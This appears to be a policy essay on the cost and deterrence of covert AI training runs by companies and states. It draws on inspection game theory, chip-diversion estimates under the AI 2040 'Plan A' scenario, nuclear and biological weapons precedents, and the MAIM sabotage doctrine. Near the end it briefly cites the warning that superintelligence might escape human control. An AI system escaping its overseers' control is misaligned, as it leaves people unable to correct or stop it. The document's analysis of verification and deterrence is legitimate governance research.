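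If the agency commits to an inspection rate, a larger penalty is useful. When the company stands to lose $900 million, the agency can deter it by inspecting slightly more than 10 percent of the time, at an expected cost of about $0.2 million. The larger penalty still reduces inspections, but the company no longer hides any runs.

Avenhaus and colleagues call this arrangement leadership, because the inspector moves first by announcing a strategy. Leadership can also help when inspections sometimes raise false alarms. Avenhaus shows that false alarms can prevent full compliance when the inspector chooses only whether to check. The inspector can restore it by always checking and credibly announcing how readily it will raise an alarm.

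Committing to a random inspection schedule can fail to deter violations when the number of inspections is fixed. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the law as long as any visits remain. Once it has seen the last visit, it can break the law safely.

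Suppose an agency can inspect a company once in four quarters, and the company would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from a successful violation. The agency does best to choose the quarter at random, with a 20 percent chance for each of the first three and a 40 percent chance for the last. The company waits for the visit and breaks the law afterward, so it has a 60 percent chance of succeeding.

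A ten-month training run would rarely fit into the time left after such a visit, so it is harder to hide this way than a quick violation. The agency could still make that time risky for violators by keeping some chance of another inspection after every visit.

The promise may be hard to keep. If the policy works, inspectors find nothing, and a legislature may decide that the money is wasted. But *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) found that a formal commitment may not be necessary. In its model, one permanent inspector faces a changing population of would-be offenders who don't plan far ahead. If the inspector considers the future, it does as well as one that can commit to a fixed inspection rate.

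### What people do in experiments

Experiments support only half of Tsebelis's prediction. Rauhut (2009) divided 196 people into inspectees, who could steal money from one another, and inspectors, who could pay to catch them. Game theory predicts that heavier punishment will reduce inspections but not theft. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect" because each side's incentives change only the other side's behavior.

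*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews such experiments and reports that heavier punishment reduces inspections, as the theory predicts. But offenders also respond to the punishment more than predicted, so penalties seem to deter some violations directly.

People also adjust less sharply than the models predict. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested a system with two groups that had different chances of inspection and different fines. Participants moved between the groups depending on whether inspectors had found them obeying the rules. A simple model of imperfect reasoning explained why compliance changed less abruptly than predicted.

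A system like this could increase deterrence without more inspections overall, because a company caught once would also face closer supervision later. That threat would matter more to a company that plans many training runs than to one that needs a single model.

### Does certainty deter companies more than severity?

Evidence on crime suggests that the chance of being caught usually matters more than the size of the punishment. Becker cites two studies from the 1960s that compared rates of seven serious crimes, such as robbery and car theft, across American states. A higher chance of conviction and harsher punishment both reduced crime, but the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. The newer research that Nagin reviewed supports the same conclusion.

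Becker's explanation was that offenders enjoy risk, at least over the range of punishments they faced. That doesn't obviously apply to companies. A large company can have lawyers estimate the chance of a fine, and its shareholders can spread their money over many investments. If the company cares only about average profit, a 10 percent rise in the probability of detection deters it exactly as much as a 10 percent rise in the loss from being caught.

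Companies may still respond more to the chance of detection than to the size of the fine, for different reasons. In the example of the ban, suppose secrecy adds 40 percent to the cost of the run. A government could make hiding unprofitable by raising the detection probability from 25 to 47 percent, or by raising the fine from $500 million to about $1.5 billion, which is close to the EU's maximum for a company of this size. A company that couldn't pay such a fine, or expected a court to reduce it, would respond only to the higher chance of detection.

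Delay weakens fines further. If a company expects a return of 10 percent a year on its money, a $500 million fine due in five years costs it the equivalent of $310 million today. Early detection avoids this problem and can also stop the run before it produces a model.

Inspectors can make detection more certain without inspecting more often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices 80 percent of the faults in those it checks. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 percent in one year and 69 percent over three. If the auditor noticed every fault in the same 8 controls, these figures would rise to 40 and 78 percent. The paper recommends automated checks and closer attention to the riskiest controls over hiring more auditors. For hidden training runs, the equivalent would be following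 up on missing chips or paying for tips.

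## What covert training costs a state

A state that hides a training run pays less than a company for electricity and more for security. Its total premium for secrecy is probably as large as a company's or somewhat larger, but a state can afford it far more easily. An openly declared run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $60 million, and a large government could pay ten times that without difficulty.

Chips are harder for a government to get, because only a few factories make them and other countries restrict and count them. *AI 2040*, a policy scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, estimates that China could secretly divert roughly half a percent of the world's AI computing power before an international deal took effect.

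### What a government gets more cheaply

A government that controls its utilities can connect a secret site to the grid without facing the questions a company would. At a 13 MW site with 10,000 H100s, paying the ordinary grid price lowers the cost of electricity from 10.3 to 7 percent of the declared bill. Electricity from a power plant the state already owns isn't free, since the state could sell it to someone else, but it adds no premium.

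Governments also own military bases and weapons laboratories that already have fences, guards and secrecy rules. Using these sites saves only a limited amount of money, because an ordinary base lacks the cooling and electrical equipment that thousands of AI chips need. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for a secure American program, concludes that the program would need a new data center with security built in from the start. It also warns that essential infrastructure takes years to obtain.

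A company's costs include taxes, which a government pays to itself. China's import tax, for example, could account for nearly all of the markup on B300 servers in late 2025.

A state can also absorb losses that would ruin a company, or that a company would struggle to justify to its shareholders. An owner who abandons the chips after a ten-month run pays almost four times what a declared run would cost, or about $235 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. In the Manhattan Project, the United States built plants for several ways of producing bomb material before it knew which would work.

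A military program loses no sales by keeping its model secret, and its own government does not fine it. Other countries, however, may respond with sanctions or force.

### Security slows the work

Secret government projects commonly divide staff into compartments, groups that learn only what they need for their own task. This limits what a single spy or informant can reveal, but it also means a team may spend weeks on a problem another team has already solved. For this reason, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, held regular meetings across its divisions, although the general in charge preferred to keep the groups apart.

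If compartments make the work 10 percent slower, the delay raises the entire bill, as any loss of useful work does.

The table compares a company and a state that each hide a 10^26 run at one 13 MW site and buy chips at the normal price. The company's figures are the middle estimates for such a site. The state's figures assume that it uses grid power, employs about 26 additional guards at $120,000 a year each, and loses 10 percent of the useful work to compartmentalization and outages.

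| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 73 | 73 |
| Facility | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Electricity | 10.3 | 7 |
| Staff and guards | 2 | 5 |
| **Bill** | 106.9 | 106.6 |
| Share of work that still counts | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| **Premium** | 8% | 18% |

The 10 percent loss is a guess, and it accounts for the whole difference between the state's premium and the company's. With the company's 1 percent loss, the state's premium would also be 8 percent. With either loss, secrecy adds less than $11 million to the cost of the run.

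Experts who can work in secret are scarce. *America's Superintelligence Project* points out that many researchers in American AI laboratories are foreign nationals, who would be hard to clear for secret work. Background checks take months even for citizens. A government can offer higher pay, but it can't quickly increase the number of people with experience of very large training runs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that measures against spies can drive scientists out of a project, and that secrecy may make AI systems more opaque and therefore riskier.

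### Weaker domestic chips

A country under export controls may have to use its own chips. Computing power from Huawei's chips costs about 30 percent more than computing power at an American site, according to ChinaTalk's figures.

The 30 percent handicap from using Huawei's chips adds to the premium for secrecy only if the country could use imported chips at American prices for a declared run. In that case, the 30 percent compounds with the other costs, and the state's premium rises from 18 percent to about 54 percent. If the country would use Huawei's chips for both runs, the handicap raises the cost of both by the same proportion, and the premium stays at 18 percent.

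ChinaTalk's figures also imply that Huawei's chips need about twice as much power for the same work. Half a million H100-equivalents would draw about 450 MW in Nvidia's recent racks and perhaps 900 MW in Huawei's. Satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 MW, so a state using Huawei's racks would have to divide the 900 MW among 90 sites to keep each within that limit.

Domestic chips help a secret project because no foreign exporter has a record of selling them. But China's chips have depended on foreign parts. *The H20 Problem*, by the American think tank Institute for Progress, reports that Huawei stockpiled chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) and high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also helped produce more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI companies, sometimes in violation of American rules.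 Such a stockpile lets a country make chips after imports stop, but only until the parts run out, and its foreign suppliers know roughly how many they delivered.

### Why chips run out before money

China has planned to spend about $295 billion on a national network of data centers that would rely mostly on domestic chips, according to *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026). The hardware for a large secret project would take only a small part of such a budget. Figures from *AI 2040*, as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), imply a price of about $6,400 to $10,000 per H100-equivalent in 2029, when the imagined deal takes place. At those prices, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would cost $10 billion to $15 billion, or 3 to 5 percent of the Chinese plan. At the American price of a B300 server in 2026, they would cost about $41 billion.

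Money would matter more if the state had to buy everything on the black market. At the December 2026 price, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would cost $225 billion, three-quarters of the plan. But nobody could have found that many for sale, since smugglers had brought only about 660,000 into China by the end of 2025.

Buyers with plenty of money also report trouble getting chips. IFP cites the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, who said that chip bans had held the company back but a lack of money never had. The United States has had trouble too, although it faces no export controls. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) describes a secret package to help intelligence agencies such as the CIA get chips and infrastructure during a critical shortage. If the $9 billion were spent entirely on B300 servers at the American price,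 it would buy about 330,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 40 training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year.

Every chip in a secret project is also one fewer for open projects. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Diverting 1.5 million of those to a secret project would have left a quarter for the rest of the country. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that China will do nearly the opposite and concentrate scarce chips in clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese developer can come close to American ones.

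The choice gets easier as a state's total stock of chips grows. If China kept its present share of about 9 percent in a world with 280 million H100-equivalents, it would have 25 million, and 1.5 million would be 6 percent of that. Diverting that many would be easier still if nobody knew the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says estimates vary widely and urges the US government to find out the real figure. CSIS expects China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses.

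### How much China could divert before a deal

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, make nearly all AI research public, and let each other inspect their data centers. The scenario recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but its authors don't expect it to happen. Hamamoto reports that they give it a 3 to 15 percent chance.

One estimate assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries acted competently. Under those assumptions, by the start of the deal China could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent interval, which leaves a 20 percent chance that the true figure lies outside it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a member of the group that made the estimate, gives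 a median of roughly 0.5 percent. It suggests that an American project could probably hide a similar share, though the group has studied that case less closely.

In absolute terms, the median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before adjusting for the chance that someone discovers the project. If the world had 280 million at the time, as figures in Hamamoto imply, the interval would run from 280,000 to 3.9 million. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

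The inspections in *AI 2040* would leave a gap of about this size. In Hamamoto's description, companies first declare their large purchases and sales, and within a year inspectors account for the chips of every company with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1 percent of all computing power sold remains untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or owners scrapped old chips. Satellite images then help find half of it. For the remaining 0.5 percent, both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward. A state wouldn't control all of it, because some of those chips no longer work and others belong to private owners.

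The estimates depend on how early a state starts. A government that foresaw a deal three years in advance could divert chips for longer, but there would be fewer chips in the world in those earlier years. The world's total roughly doubles every year between Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 and the scenario's figure for 2029. At that rate, about half the chips that existed when the deal began would be less than a year old, so the final year before a deal matters most.

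An openly declared national project could be much larger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that the United States could bring together about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with new hardware costing around $230 billion a year. That is 18 times the number in the median Chinese project and 54 times the number in the scenario branch. The US chips could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

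On the same assumptions, the hidden project's 500,000 H100-equivalents could still perform 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is 56 times California's threshold and 5,600 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The state could keep its chips in fairly large groups and so avoid most of the loss in computation that a company would incur by using thousands of tiny sites.

### From a share of chips to years of delay

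*AI 2040* predicts that a hidden project would progress slowly because it would have so little computing power. Developers need chips to test new ideas as well as to train finished models. In the scenario branch, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents work on AI research, so the hidden project has one chip for every 200 used in open research. Hamamoto reports a calculation by the *AI 2040* team that turning about 1.5 percent of the world's computing power into a decisive advantage would take more than a decade.

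A simple model shows what this depends on:

**years for the hidden project = years for the open world × (open research chips / hidden chips)^λ**

The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up with more chips. If λ is 1, doubling the chips doubles the speed. The actual value is probably lower, because large groups repeat one another's experiments and some work can't go faster with more chips. If λ is 0.5, a project needs four times as many chips to go twice as fast.

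The table assumes that the open world, if it raced, could get from automated programming to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in one year, which is roughly what the authors expect without a deal. For the two larger projects, open research has 140 million H100-equivalents, half of 280 million.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years if λ = 1 | Years if λ = 0.5 | Years if λ = 0.5, with leaks |
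|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 | 14 | 9 |
| 1.5 million | 93 | 10 | 7 |
| 3.9 million | 36 | 6 | 5 |

With an exponent of 0.5, the median project takes about a decade and the largest takes six years. A project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would take more than ten years only if the exponent were above about 0.65. Nobody has measured the exponent for research of this kind. If it were 0.3, the project with 500,000 chips would take about five years.

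### Leaked algorithms and aging chips

The last column of the table takes leaks into account. A hidden project can read published research, and Plan A would make almost all of it public. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that 38 percent of the open world's total progress would reach covert projects in a usable form. This assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, of which 67 percent leaks, and half from computing power, which helps a covert project only if it steals finished models. It would get about 10 percent of those. (The post labels the 67 percent as the share defended, but its total is correct only if that is the share that leaks.)

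Suppose the open world makes the same progress in ten years under the deal, as it does in the scenario between 2030 and 2040. It then makes a tenth of that progress each year, and the hidden project gains 3.8 percentage points a year from leaks. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, the project gains another 7.1 points a year from its own work. If the two gains don't overlap, it would finish in about nine years, instead of 14 without leaks, and reach superintelligence before the countries that kept to the deal.

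Stricter secrecy about open research would slow the hidden project. The same post estimates that if only selected auditors and researchers could see new algorithms, leaks would fall to 24 percent and the hidden project would take about 11 years. If those people also had almost no contact with the outside, leaks would fall to 7 percent and the project would take about 13 years. But outsiders would have less information to judge whether open AI projects were safe, which the authors consider a serious loss. They prefer to publish research and have the open world progress mainly by adding chips, which a covert project can't copy.

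Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a stronger objection about leaks. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish new algorithms, even those an international body considered too dangerous to use. A hidden project could use those algorithms while its lawful competitors could not, so it might benefit more from the published research. Forethought also worries that a project with many declared chips could break the deal and adopt every forbidden technique almost at once, and that it might then reach superintelligence within a week. A state planning to do that would have little need for hidden chips.

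**Aging chips** would slow the hidden project. If inspectors watched every chip factory, the state couldn't replace chips that failed. Without leaks, the project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would take about 18 years instead of 14 if 5 percent of its chips failed each year, and about 26 years if 10 percent did. With leaks and a 10 percent failure rate, it would take 11 years. The failure rate over such a long period is unknown because the chips developers use today are only a few years old.

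A long project would also become harder to hide as detection methods improved. The authors expect that by 2040, technologies such as reliable lie detectors would make them very confident that no covert project remained. They think inspectors would very likely find a project of this size even without such advances, but they are less sure of this.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* nevertheless puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other countries to respond, at around 20 percent. That estimate allows for the possibility that neither government tries. The post describes the collapse of the deal as a bigger danger, with about a 50 percent chance that it breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years.

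### When a small number of chips matters more

Measuring a hidden project by its share of the world's computing power can make it look weaker than it is. By some estimates, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, nearly the same as an H100. If AI programs ever used computation as efficiently as brains do, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do as much thinking as about 1.5 million people. The programs would not need sleep and could all share the same training. That might be enough to develop new weapons or better AI, however many chips the rest of the world had.

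The advantage a state gains from hidden chips also depends on how many chips other countries keep. If 200 million H100-equivalents are in open use, 100,000 hidden ones are 0.05 percent of the total and give their owner little military or economic advantage. Some proposals for stopping AI development would dismantle the chip industry. If the rest of the world destroyed all but 200,000 H100-equivalents under such a proposal, the same 100,000 would be a third of what remained, and no one could quickly build more to catch up.

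However, dismantling advanced computing would make a hidden project harder to use. A state that wanted to turn a secret AI into military power would probably need factories, robots and more chips. Other countries would then be more likely to notice these, and might attack before the state finished building them.

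## When hiding a run pays for a state

A large government can afford almost any premium for a model it considers vital, so the extra cost of secrecy deters it only if the model is worth fairly little. Fines would not deter it, but other governments can end the agreement, restart their own programs, impose sanctions, or sabotage or bomb the project. Past weapons programs suggest that other governments use force against weak states and may do almost nothing to a nuclear power.

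### The break-even premium for a government

The break-even formula for companies also works for a government, with one change. A regulator that discovers a company's hidden run can usually make the company stop. Nobody can order a state to stop, so it loses its model only if other countries stop the project themselves.

A state that hides 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the median estimate for a Chinese project before a deal, would spend $15 billion on the chips at the upper price implied by *AI 2040*. An 18 percent premium for secrecy brings the total to $17.7 billion. The table shows the detection probability above which hiding no longer pays, if success is worth either $50 billion or $500 billion more to the state than keeping the agreement and sanctions would cost it $200 billion.

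| Response of other states on discovery | Success worth $50 billion | Success worth $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | no probability is enough | no probability is enough |
| Sanctions | 16% | no probability is enough |
| They stop the project | 65% | 96% |
| They stop it and impose sanctions | 13% | 69% |

If the model has the larger value, these sanctions fail to deter the state even when detection is certain, because the state gains more from keeping the model than it loses. Stopping the project works better because it denies the state the model.

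If the premium rises to 620 percent, the estimate for tiny sites and black-market chips, the total cost rises to $108 billion. Hiding is then never worthwhile for the smaller prize. For the larger one, the detection probability needed in the last row falls only from 69 to 56 percent.

### Which penalties other states would carry out

Threatened penalties deter a state only to the extent that it expects its rivals to impose them. If it sees a one-in-four chance of $200 billion in sanctions, the expected cost is $50 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats well-resourced states as the main threat but does not cover enforcement.

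Ending the agreement also hurts the side that ends it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. An AI treaty could increase this reluctance. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that considers superintelligence deadly would be unlikely to end the treaty over a small violation.

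Rivals that feel threatened are more likely to restart their own programs, since restarting protects them as well as punishing the violator. They could also do it quickly, because the draft treaty keeps existing chips in monitored facilities instead of destroying them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would let a country that broke the agreement move fast. A state with 1.5 million hidden chips could end up racing countries with a hundred times as many.

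Sanctions reduce trade for the countries that impose them, and the draft treaty gives the two most likely violators a way to block collective action. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an accused state has five days to answer an inquiry. If the treaty's Executive Council confirms a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. But the council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and must decide unanimously. Unless the rules exclude the accused from the vote, either country could veto a finding against itself, as it can in the UN Security Council, though the other could still impose sanctions alone.

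The treaty's rules for leaving might encourage cheating. A state must give 12 months' notice before it leaves, during which the other members can make sure that it doesn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A state that wants to build superintelligence therefore has a reason to stay in the treaty and hide its work.

Under Article XII of the treaty version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any member with credible evidence may sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware without the council's approval, though it would normally try sanctions first. Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a country whose data centers had been bombed might not keep that promise.

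Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be most likely to take that risk if it could see the rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. The threat of attack is therefore weakest early on, when the project would be easiest to stop, and if the project is hidden, rivals may never see warning signs.

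### Iran's nuclear program

Iran has lost far more to sanctions than it is known to have spent on its nuclear program. *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (Vaez and Sadjadpour, 2013) estimates that the Bushehr nuclear power plant cost almost $11 billion and that the program cost Iran well over $100 billion in lost foreign investment and oil revenue. The German broadcaster DW cites a lower estimate of about $5 billion for completing Bushehr. Neither Bushehr figure includes the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, which Iran began building in secret and which more closely resemble a covert training run.

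Later estimates of the losses are larger but less reliable. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government, calculates that Iran's economy would have reached $828 billion in 2024, instead of about $400 billion, if it had kept growing by 5.9 percent a year. Few economies grow that fast for so long. The Middle East Forum's *Will Iranians Finally Get Rid of the Nuclear Burden?* puts the loss in oil and goods trade since 2012 at $1.5 trillion. It estimates that sanctions added 20 to 25 percent to the cost of $800 billion in imports, which accounts for at most $200 billion of the loss. Most of the total must therefore be exports that Iran might otherwise have sold.

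Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Estimated Iranian economic damage from war approaches $150 billion* gives a total that combines destroyed property with lost oil and gas revenue. Nuclear sites account for only part of that total, which also includes damage to missile factories, air bases, ships and air defenses.

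Iran's enrichment site at Natanz became public in 2002, and the country still had an enrichment program when the bombing began in 2025. Iran accepted losses at least nine times the cost of the Bushehr reactor, and few companies could survive losses that large. Its leaders didn't bear most of them personally, and Vaez and Sadjadpour write that a ban on open media coverage prevented public debate about whether the program was worth its cost. Sanctions didn't end the program, but the threat of force may have deterred the last step, since Iran had not built a bomb by the time of the attacks.

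### Iraq's secret enrichment effort

Iraq spent billions of dollars on an inefficient but unexpected method of enriching uranium. Its calutrons separated uranium isotopes with large magnets, a technique the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, estimates that the calutrons cost up to $8 billion. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the cost of the whole program from 1981 to 1991 at $5 billion to $10 billion. That is roughly $12 billion to $24 billion at 2026 prices, about as much as the hidden AI project in the table above, though Iraq had fewer than 20 million people.

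The money had produced little by 1991. Iraq declared about 1.3 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, while a bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* expressed more doubt, because Iraq had not yet shown that it could move from a pilot plant to large-scale production. Nobody has estimated what an equally capable open program would have cost, so these figures can't be used to calculate how much secrecy added to the cost.

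Iraq also kept its secret better than the leak rates from American scandals would suggest. Davis and Kay estimate that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Even if average staffing over the decade was half that, we would expect about 33 leaks at the higher of Grimes's rates. Yet the United States did not learn the program's extent before the Gulf War. People in a dictatorship have more to fear from talking, and many of the workers may not have known what they were building.

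Iraq was punished mostly for invading Kuwait, not for hiding a nuclear program. The coalition that went to war over the invasion destroyed or badly damaged most of the nuclear sites with air strikes in 1991, and inspectors disabled the rest, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Without the invasion, Iraq would probably have had a small nuclear arsenal by the mid-1990s, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998). Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with the larger and better hidden effort described here.

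### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program for years while belonging to a treaty that banned it. The United States had announced the end of its own program in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Leitenberg describes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* how Moscow first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, then changed its position in 1971. The treaty took effect in 1975 without any inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

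The program survived strong suspicion as well. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the United States had no right to inspect the site. Clear evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major weapons institute, defected to Britain. The American and British governments then confronted Moscow in private to preserve their improving relations with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They did not leave the treaty or impose sanctions over the program.

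Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed that the United States was still making it too. American intelligence had encouraged that belief by spreading false stories. When a treaty has no inspections, a state may therefore cheat to match violations that aren't happening.

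### Where the comparison with AI fails

Foreign powers bombed Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but not the nuclear-armed Soviet Union. Three cases can't establish a rule, and nobody can study programs that never came to light. But the states most able to hide a large AI project, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons, and sanctions against either would cost the rest of the world much more than sanctions against those three countries did.

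A hidden model loses value as other models improve, whereas a few nuclear bombs can protect a government for decades. A state with enough chips could also finish a training run before sanctions had much effect, while Iraq needed more than ten years to get close to a bomb.

Monitors can track advanced chips more easily than germs, which a laboratory can grow from a small sample. But a finished AI project is harder to stop than a nuclear weapons program. Bombing an enrichment plant removes the ability to make bomb material, while a state can copy a trained model to another site before an attack.

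### Inspections that reveal too much

The chance of detection also depends on which inspections a state will accept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections strong enough to catch cheating may also expose a country's military weaknesses.

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might secretly arm. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a deal prevents cheating if

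**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λP − k**

The right side is the temptation to cheat in one period. Secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success leaves the state better off by P than if its rival had caught and punished it. On the left, S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become known, or if it fails and monitoring detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ.

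Suppose S is $50 billion, P is $200 billion, the cost of secret arming (k) is $5 billion and the chance of success (λ) is 10 percent. The temptation is then $15 billion, and monitoring has to detect at least 22 percent of failed attempts. Doubling the cost of secret arming halves this requirement to 11 percent. If the chance of success doubles instead, the requirement rises from 22 to 63 percent, so monitoring of AI training would have to catch many more failed attempts if a hidden project could succeed quickly.

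Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was complying, some level of imperfect monitoring would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But better access may also help the inspecting side plan an attack or win an arms race. Above a certain level of openness, that side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. If preventing cheating takes more openness than that, no deal can work.

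Iraq after 1991 is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled his personal security, which had also hidden the weapons programs. Saddam had good reason to fear the inspections, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

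Punishing states that comply weakens deterrence. If a state faces a 60 percent chance of punishment when it cheats and a 20 percent chance when it complies, complying lowers its risk by only 40 percentage points. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make deals harder to sustain.

Better-designed inspections can solve the problem. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones. Between the world wars, naval powers limited large warships without any inspections because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could switch from civilian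 to military production.

AI data centers are more like the aircraft factories. The same chips can serve customers, design weapons or train a banned model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states don't want to give up valuable civilian uses of a technology in order to limit its military uses. An inspector might also see secret algorithms or military projects. A device that measured how much training a site did without revealing the model could serve the same purpose as the missile sensor.

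Such a device would help only at declared sites. A state would more likely hide a run at a military base, where inspections reveal the most and governments resist them hardest. Coe and Vaynman say this is why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI treaty could have the same gap. Vaynman argues in a later book that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals who expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive inspections.

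### Would any premium deter a state that expects to win?

Skeptics think that a small hidden project would gain too little to justify the risk. *AI 2040* supports them, since it estimates that reaching a decisive advantage would take more than a decade. Rendall and colleagues report similar doubts about the military value of a lead. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If the skeptics are right, the gain is closer to $50 billion than to $500 billion, and a moderate risk of sanctions would be enough to deter a state.

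Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the gain could be far larger. In their view, a state with sole control of superhuman AI scientists could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Once AI systems did all the research on their successors, a short lead could become impossible to close. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja answer, doubt that one country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.

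No realistic premium would matter to a government that expects total victory. If success were worth $5 trillion, a 620 percent premium, $200 billion in sanctions and a promise to stop the project would together deter it only if the probability of detection were at least 94 percent. Such a government might also believe that a rival was about to win, and would then compare the cost of hiding with what it would lose if the rival won.

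The two sides disagree partly about how fast a project with few chips could improve its own AI, and partly about whether the winner would stay in control. Rendall and colleagues warn that superintelligence might escape human control. If leaders believed this, success would be worth much less to them and perhaps even count as a loss, so convincing them of the danger could deter them more than a higher premium would. But Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely either to start a secret project or to stop someone else's.

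### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival succeeded, rather than retaliate after an attack as in the nuclear doctrine. It would start with covert sabotage, then move up to cyberattacks and, if those failed, air strikes on data centers.

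The threat targets what the state hopes to gain, so it could work where sanctions don't. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it is also practical, because the most advanced AI needs data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Protecting them would take time and money away from research.

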